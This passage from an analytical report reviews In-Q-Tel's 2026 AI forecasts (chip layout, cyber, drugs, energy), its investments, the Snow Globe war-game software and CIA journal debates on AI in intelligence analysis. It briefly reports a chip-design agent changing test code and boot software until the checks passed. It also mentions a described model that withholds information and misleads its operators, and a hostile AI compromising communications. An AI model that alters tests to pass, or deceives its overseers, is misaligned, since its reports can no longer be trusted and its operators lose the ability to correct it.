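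| Nuclear start-ups will begin demonstrating small reactors | Nascent | A start-up runs a reactor | End of 2026 |
| Grid start-ups will draw more venture capital and install equipment | Accelerating | Funding above the 2025 level, and equipment in use | End of 2026 |

#### Chip layout

The 2028 claim, about chip design, is the most exact. IQT expected AI to help with the design, but thought that tools which "independently map functional designs into physical layouts" would take at least two more years. Engineers first describe in code what a chip should do, then turn that description into a physical layout by placing a very large number of tiny components and wiring them so that signals arrive on time. The result is a file that a factory can use.

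Krishna and colleagues reported such a result in the same month as the forecast. Their agent turned the written brief into a layout file without human help, and produced several versions of a processor that met its timing targets at 1.48 GHz. They compared its performance with a 2011 Intel Celeron's. By November, *ChipOmni* (2026) described a larger design, a small system on a chip with 224,181 working cells in 5.42 square millimetres. People gave the agent a specification and did not intervene after it started. When the chip's input and output pins kept failing to match, the agent changed the boot program, the test code and parts of the processor. Checking software then found no design-rule violations and no differences between the layout and the intended circuit.

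IQT has a partial defence. The sentence about 2028 concerned tools that "fully address complex semiconductor physics", and Design Conductor worked through existing layout software instead of replacing it. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found in September that the commercial agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens did the same. Passing software checks is also easier than manufacturing a chip that works, and neither design was close to the most advanced commercial chips. *3nm SoC Design Gains Agentic AI via Cadence and Socionext* (Hart, 2026) reported in October that the chip designer Socionext was extending its AI agents to the layout of large 3-nanometre chips, which is especially laborious.

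Even so, the prediction was wrong as written. IQT chose independent chip layout as its example of what AI would not soon do, and an agent did it that month. A narrower claim, that no commercial tool will handle the most advanced chips alone before 2028, could still prove correct.

IQT was more accurate on the near-term half of the claim, which concerned commercial tools. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reported on September 28 that Synopsys had announced seven specialised agents and planned a general release by the end of the year. It is less clear whether such tools lower the expertise required, since someone still has to know what to put in a 219-word brief. IQT also wrote that China would "try" to use AI design tools to reduce its dependence on Western ones, which would be wrong only if China made no attempt.

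#### The other claims

IQT was right about training methods, but its prediction was hard to get wrong. It expected labs to work on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a good result, and on new combinations of training stages, so that models could finish human tasks on their own. Models do this in Design Conductor and ChipOmni, although both give little information about how much the labs spent or which methods mattered. IQT also wrote that new systems "may" learn to manage teams of agents without full retraining, which is too hedged to be proved wrong.

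The cyber forecast is bolder. IQT expected AI agents to make attacks faster, larger and easier for unskilled people "than ever before", but gave no baseline for those comparisons, such as the usual time from break-in to theft in 2025. The US government treated the subject as pressing. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026) records a June 12 panel on an executive order that the administration had issued ten days earlier. The order is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how attacks changed. The forecast was probably right in direction, though its stronger comparisons are unproven. It is too early to judge the claim that companies would buy testing software in place of outside services.

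A single year is too short to judge the drug forecast. Companies can shorten the search for a promising molecule within months, but trials in patients, which are the only way to show whether the molecule works, take years. IQT also predicted that companies with automated laboratories would "likely attract significant investor attention". It had already contributed to that attention by investing in one itself. In-Q-Tel's recap for autumn 2025 listed Lila Sciences, which combines machine learning with automated experiments, as a new investment.

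The other claims with a natural deadline concern power for data centres. IQT predicted that nuclear start-ups would "begin inaugural demonstrations" in 2026, with commercial use later in the decade, and that grid start-ups would install equipment within the year. In early December, it is slightly too early for a final verdict on either. The nuclear claim also depends on what counts as a demonstration. A reactor that sustains a chain reaction plainly would, but a company might also call a test of the cooling system without any fuel a demonstration.

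### Publishing and investing

IQT ended the forecast by promising to fund and support start-ups that advance the trends it had predicted. Its portfolio overlaps considerably with those trends. The recap that announced the forecast also listed new investments in Armadin, whose AI agents attack a customer's systems to find security holes, and in Prometheus Hyperscale, which builds data centres that run on clean energy.

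Bekele and colleagues published their post on world models on February 25, 2026, before In-Q-Tel's investment in Odyssey, a world-model company, was announced. Cameron (2026), in *Our $325M Fundraise to Accelerate World Simulation*, named In-Q-Tel among Odyssey's investors on June 8. Odyssey put the round at $310 million in a press release, without explaining the difference. In-Q-Tel then listed the company in its spring recap. These dates don't show whether In-Q-Tel decided to publish or to invest first, since it has not disclosed when its talks with Odyssey began, and a large funding round can take months to arrange.

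A suspicious reader could take the post as promotion. Calling a technology foundational may draw customers and other investors to the field, which helps anyone who owns part of a company in it, and some IQT trustees have held stakes in companies that IQT funded. The post on AI-written code gives this reading some support. Bocknek and Lewis recommended several security companies, including Dreadnode, without mentioning that In-Q-Tel had listed Dreadnode as a new investment in early 2025. They also recommended Protect AI, which, according to IQT's *Protect AI Recognized for its ML Security Operations Platform* (2024), won a start-up contest that IQT co-hosted.

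The more generous reading is that IQT studies a field, decides that it matters and then invests, as the firm is supposed to do. In slides for a US energy department event, IQT (2024) offered governments early access to start-ups and insight into coming technology, and its 2016 survey of deep learning was work of this kind. The world-models post fits this reading better than the post on code does, because it doesn't name Odyssey and has a whole section on what could go wrong.

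For world models, informed investing is the more likely explanation, but both motives can operate at once. Either way, IQT's purchase of shares in Odyssey doesn't confirm the prediction. The post and the investment probably reflect the same judgement by IQT, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### Misalignment and loss of control

IQT appears to have published nothing devoted to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or to people losing control of such a system. A web search for IQT pages on alignment, human control and autonomous agents found nothing on the subject, and neither did a check of the titles in nine quarterly recaps between autumn 2023 and spring 2026. The spring 2024 recap is typical, listing posts on manufacturing, satellite networks and engineered biology. The check left out the autumn 2024 and spring 2025 recaps, and titles do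 not always show what a post discusses, so IQT may have covered the subject, but these results suggest it was a low priority.

The IQT items closest to the subject of misalignment concern other kinds of safety. IQT's recap for winter 2023–24 lists an article by its senior fellows Bob Gleichauf and Dan Geer, who argued that watermarks could not yet reliably mark text as AI-written. It also lists a roundtable on President Biden's executive order on AI, where the reported concerns were that regulation might slow American innovation and burden small companies most. Bowsher called the "black box" of AI decision-making an important focus for IQT, and Bekele and colleagues wanted operators to be able to check a world model's assumptions and confidence. Both ideas would help people supervise a misaligned system, but neither Bowsher nor Bekele and colleagues raised the possibility of misalignment.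 In its 2026 forecast, IQT described the danger from AI agents as coming from attackers who use them, and did not discuss agents that act against their own operators.

Other national-security bodies have written about this openly. A 2023 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, urged the office that oversees US intelligence agencies to address "explainability, alignment, and control problems" before deploying any AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control describes a model that withholds information, then misleads people, then acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. The institute proposes borrowing the intelligence practice of "indications and warning", or watching for early signs of a threat. IQT may discuss the same risks in its private briefings. Its public writing tends to cover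 problems that a start-up can sell a product to solve, which may explain the gap better than any settled view that the risk is small.

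## What does IQT's joint work with the CIA say about using AI?

Staff from IQT and the CIA argued in December 2025 that conversational AI can help intelligence officers do their jobs, and that war games are a safe place to learn to use it. Their main evidence was one game with six players, who all had AI assistants. In a second article, three of the same authors imagined AI helping to steer the behaviour of foreign adversaries. Later writers in the CIA's journal have been more cautious, but all see some use for AI.

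### The authors and the journal

IQT works under contract to the CIA, but most of its public writing comes from IQT alone and is only indirect evidence of what the agency thinks. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) is more direct evidence because three of its five authors came from the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation. Jessica Smith and Elizabeth VanderVeen worked on AI and digital strategy there, and Rachel Grunspan was a former director of its Digital Futures group. The other two authors, data scientist Daniel Hogan and Andrea Brennen, were from IQT Labs. Brennen, whose surname the journal prints as Brennan, had worked on the audits.

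The article appeared in *Studies in Intelligence*, which the CIA produces mainly for government officials and releases to the public in unclassified extracts. Every article carries a disclaimer that the views are the author's own and do not reflect official positions of the US government. Under the editorial policy printed in the March 2026 issue, a board of current and former intelligence staff accepts an article if it contributes to the literature of intelligence, whether or not the board agrees with it. The joint article is therefore good evidence of what a few CIA strategists thought in 2025, and people in such posts are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

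### How Snow Globe plays a war game

In a war game, people decide how they would respond to an imagined crisis. Some games limit players to a fixed menu of moves, and computers have played those for decades. Snow Globe plays open-ended games, in which players can respond with anything that would be possible in real life. Hogan and Brennen (2024) described how it works in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* and released the code.

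A game starts with a scenario. A person can write it, or the software's moderator, called the control, can have a language model expand a short prompt into a full situation, identify the key figures and write plot developments to introduce later. Each player then receives the history of the game so far, a persona to play and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" Players can be models or people, and each writes a plan, with people reading the text and typing their answers on a web page. Players can also form a team, whose leader merges their answers into one.

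The control judges the moves by passing all the plans to a model with the instruction to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month". Real crises also include events that no leader ordered, such as riots, and Hogan and Brennen found that they could get these by adding "Include unexpected consequences." The narrative is added to the history, and the next turn begins. Afterwards, a user can ask the control about the game, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer. A person can take over any of these jobs, including the moderator's.

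One published game concerns two invented countries in Central Asia. Azuristan is a corrupt democracy with Western backing and ten nuclear weapons, and Crimsonia is an autocracy with eight. Tyriana, a mostly ethnic Crimsonian province of Azuristan, has declared independence, and its leaders have asked Crimsonia to defend it. The researchers supplied this scenario and instructed a model to play both heads of government and avoid war at all costs.

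Azuristan's president proposed talks, economic help for Tyriana if it stayed, and a stronger force on the border. Crimsonia's premier, who could not see that plan, chose to support Tyriana's independence while negotiating, and to keep the army ready but restrained. In the control's account of the following month, several of Tyriana's leaders defected to Azuristan, foreign governments threatened sanctions if the talks failed, and ethnic tensions flared in other parts of both countries. Neither player had planned the defections. The model also misspelled the province's name as "Tyria" in the premier's plan, and the control's narrative repeated the mistake, which shows that an error in one step can pass to the next.

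Hogan and Brennen also ran HAIWIRE, an IQT Labs exercise about AI accidents, in which the model had to manage a company whose chess robot had broken a child's finger. A small group of people needs 20 minutes or more for a full game, while the Snow Globe software took less than a minute.

Speed makes it practical to repeat a game and see the range of outcomes. Hogan and Brennen ran the Tyriana crisis 20 times for each of three pairings of leaders, with a single move covering a year. Two "doves", who put peace first, entered armed conflict once. A dove in Azuristan and a "hawk" in Crimsonia fought 4 times, and two hawks fought 14 times.

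Hogan and Brennen took this as a sign of realism, since an earlier study by other researchers had concluded that language models did not account properly for players' backgrounds. The evidence is weak, because the hawks had instructions to pursue their aims even if that required starting a war, so the result mostly shows that the model follows instructions. Chance alone would also produce a gap at least as wide as the one between one conflict and four about a third of the time. Hogan and Brennen warned against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

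The choice of model also matters. Hogan and Brennen recommended a version of Mistral 7B, which is small enough to run on a gaming laptop and so suits users who can't send their information outside their organization. But in later tests, Brennan and colleagues found that Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomacy even when its persona called for something else, and that a larger model did so less. An agency using the small model could therefore underestimate the risk of a war. IQT has since connected Snow Globe to a collection of 496 historical crises. Comparing the simulated outcomes with the real ones would be a useful check, although the real outcomes may already be in a model's training data.

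### The April 2025 game

In the joint project, people made the decisions and AI advised them. The aim was to learn how officers might work with an AI assistant, without using classified material or risking a real failure. (The article's definition of human–AI teaming came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which Brennan and colleagues credit in an endnote.)

The team began with a trial run on Mistral 7B. The team had asked participants what they wanted in an assistant and built one for each, but the assistants behaved much alike. Several participants tried to look up current events, which a small model with knowledge ending in 2022 could not do, and some became frustrated. The team suspected that ChatGPT had shaped the participants' expectations.

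For the main game, held at IQT in April 2025, the team switched to the larger GPT-4o, wrote a user guide with sample prompts and offered six ready-made assistants. The Pacifist favored the least aggressive option and the Aggressor the most aggressive. The Tactician focused on the short term, the Strategist on the long term, and the other two on detailed plans and overall goals, respectively. Six people worked with the assistants and one another on a response to a crisis between countries with fictional names.

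All six used their assistants often. They used them to get background, facts and explanations, compare options, organise information and draft text. In a survey afterwards, participants rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said the assistant had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and the same share said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Half said it could handle ambiguous prompts, and the rest were neutral.

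The article doesn't give the number of replies, but these figures probably come from four people. Four replies would fit every figure. Six would not, because six whole-number ratings can't average 4.25 and three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. If there were four, "three-quarters" means three people and "half" means two.

The survey also recorded only impressions. Everyone who replied agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", but the article reports no check of its answers, and some questions about fictional countries had no correct answer. Brennan and colleagues call hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods, a benefit in war games, because the model has to invent details about places that don't exist. It would be a serious fault in an assistant working on a real country, so high ratings in this game are a poor guide to how well the assistant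 would do that job.

The most useful observation, from the chat logs, is that the only player to ask the assistant for its sources and reasoning had much more experience of writing prompts than the others. Brennan and colleagues treat this as a sign that training will change how officers use AI. It is also a warning, because the players were generally receptive to the advice they received, and five of the six never asked where it came from.

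The article recommends that organisations tell users what a tool can do and show them several kinds of assistant before asking which they want. It also recommends providing sample prompts that produce short answers, since long answers seemed to put players off. Brennan and colleagues see value in letting officers choose the kind of advice they get. The trial was small, but it can support recommendations like these because most of them respond to problems the team observed.

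The article can't show that AI improved anyone's decisions, because nobody played without an assistant and it gives no score for the quality of the plans. The team changed the model, the instructions and the assistants between the trial run and the April game, so it couldn't tell which change helped. It also didn't compare war games with other ways of testing how people work with AI, so it had little basis for calling them "uniquely compelling". A stronger study would give assistants to half the players at random and ask outside experts to grade the plans without knowing who had help. IQT Labs had been tougher on AI in its audits, where it looked for failures. For later games, the team planned to use declassified documents and simulated intelligence reports, which would at least bring the task closer to real analysis.

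### "Emergent Intelligence"

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), the three authors from the CIA side, also wrote an article without IQT for the same issue. In *Emergent Intelligence*, they argue that the intelligence cycle is too slow. They want teams of officers and AI systems to carry out its steps at the same time, and to use what they learn to "persistently shape adversary behavior while avoiding direct confrontation".

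They expect the change to come in three phases. At first AI would automate routine processing while officers check the output, which is close to what Bowsher proposed in his 2024 essay. Next it would become a collaborator that combines many sources and helps officers develop hypotheses. Finally it would monitor world events and develop strategies, and it would find and exploit chances to influence adversaries "autonomously".

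| | Brennan and colleagues | Grunspan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What AI should do | Advise officers; play allies and opponents in games | Process data, then help with analysis, then develop strategies and influence adversaries |
| What people should keep | Specialist expertise, with AI in support | Oversight, ethical judgement and the final decision |
| Risks named | False information, overlong answers, unrealistic expectations, costly failures in high-stakes work | Unethical recommendations, weak data security, falling behind adversaries |
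| Evidence | A trial run and one six-player game | No experiment; the plan depends on substantial advances in AI |

Both articles call for training and for AI to work alongside officers, but they differ on how much to hand over to it. Grunspan and colleagues reserve the final decision for people. That is hard to reconcile with a system that exploits opportunities on its own, and they don't explain when a person would step in. They also expect AI to "synthesize new data to fill gaps". An analyst who lacks information about a missile site should say so, because a plausible invention could mislead everyone who reads the report. The article doesn't mention hallucination, which the same three authors discuss a few pages later in their article on Snow Globe.

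Russo (2026) objected in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* that this plan could blur the line between analysing events and advocating a policy. The CIA has long tried to influence foreign governments as well as report on them, but it would be new for the same team to design an intervention and continuously judge whether it was working, and people tend to judge their own ideas generously.

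### Is this optimism typical?

Others outside the CIA had similarly high hopes. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, said that AI could revolutionise how states conduct intelligence work.

But many people also had doubts. In 2022, the National Intelligence University (NIU) reviewed what people had written about machine learning in the intelligence agencies. According to NIU's *Caracristi Monographs*, the review started from the "many voices" that had expressed concern, and set out to collect their reasons and proposed solutions. The review is evidence that worry was common enough to deserve a study, but because it focused on concerns, it can't show whether worried people outnumbered enthusiasts.

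The 2026 articles in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* better show the range of opinion. Sean Barnes, a retired CIA officer who taught tradecraft, holds the view furthest from that of Grunspan and colleagues. In a review essay in the March issue, he calls relying on a language model for analytical conclusions "professional malpractice". Analysts have to show how they reached a judgement, he argues, and nobody can fully trace how a model produced its answer. He would let analysts use models to suggest hypotheses or challenge assumptions, and like the Snow Globe team, he thinks hallucinations can be useful for some tasks.

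Barnes's standard is good, but it rules out less than he thinks. Nobody can trace all of a human analyst's thinking either. Reviewers check the analyst's sources and argument, and they can do the same with a model's draft. Barnes replies that human errors at least follow patterns people can study and counter, which is a reason to study models' errors too.

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), Debora Pfaff, who teaches at NIU, is more concerned with how AI affects the analyst. She argues that a model that frames the problem and suggests options becomes a co-author of the analysis. She warns that analysts may give too much weight to confident prose and drift towards the same mainstream view, and that junior staff may miss the exchanges with mentors that teach them judgement. She recommends labelling AI's contributions, recording prompts, using several models and keeping audit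 logs.

Pfaff presents no measurements of her own, but the five players who never asked for sources give a little support to her worry that people trust AI too much. Her claim that AI cannot generate new knowledge is weaker. It rests partly on what language models say when asked, which is poor evidence of what they can do, and it is hard to reconcile with the chips that AI agents designed in 2026.

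The June issue of the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 70, No. 2* (2026), paired Pfaff's article with a more favourable one by Kenneth Malphurs, a serving senior analyst at the CIA. For *We Have Been Here Before*, Malphurs (2026) had an AI model replace "computer" with "AI" in an article about computers that the journal had published in 1960, changing as little else as possible. The passages on training staff, converting records and reorganising work still made sense, but those on hardware did not. A warning that smooth machine translation might be many years away now read as too cautious.

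Malphurs concluded that many of the hardest questions are more about the institution than the technology. Brennan and colleagues largely agree, since they don't expect a technical fix to settle how people and AI should work together. Malphurs also used AI to help write his article, and found it good at comparing texts and producing drafts but poor at deciding what mattered. This is one person's experience, but unlike the April game, it comes from real work.

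The two December articles contain little about spies. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA case officer now at the research organisation RAND, argues in the CIA journal's March issue that AI will make human sources more valuable. If AI makes satellite images and intercepted messages cheap for everyone, they will give less of an advantage, and information that only a person can find out will matter more. Suppose an adversary hides its important phone calls among ten times as many fakes. Interception alone might not distinguish the real calls from the fakes, but an agent on the inside could. And if people can no longer trust electronic messages, spies can still use a dead drop, leaving something in an agreed place for someone else to collect.

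Mulligan still wants case officers to use AI for tasks such as preparing to meet an agent. He also expects it to make their work harder, because cameras and drones could follow every suspected officer, and agents could use language models to invent convincing reports. He doesn't weigh these difficulties against the greater value of human sources, so the agencies could end up with fewer sources even if he is right about their value.

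Mulligan also takes seriously the possibility that people will lose control of AI, which IQT's public writing hardly mentions. He lists loss-of-control incidents among the subjects case officers should gather intelligence on. He argues that if a hostile AI system had compromised phones and email, people could still use spies' methods to organise a response.
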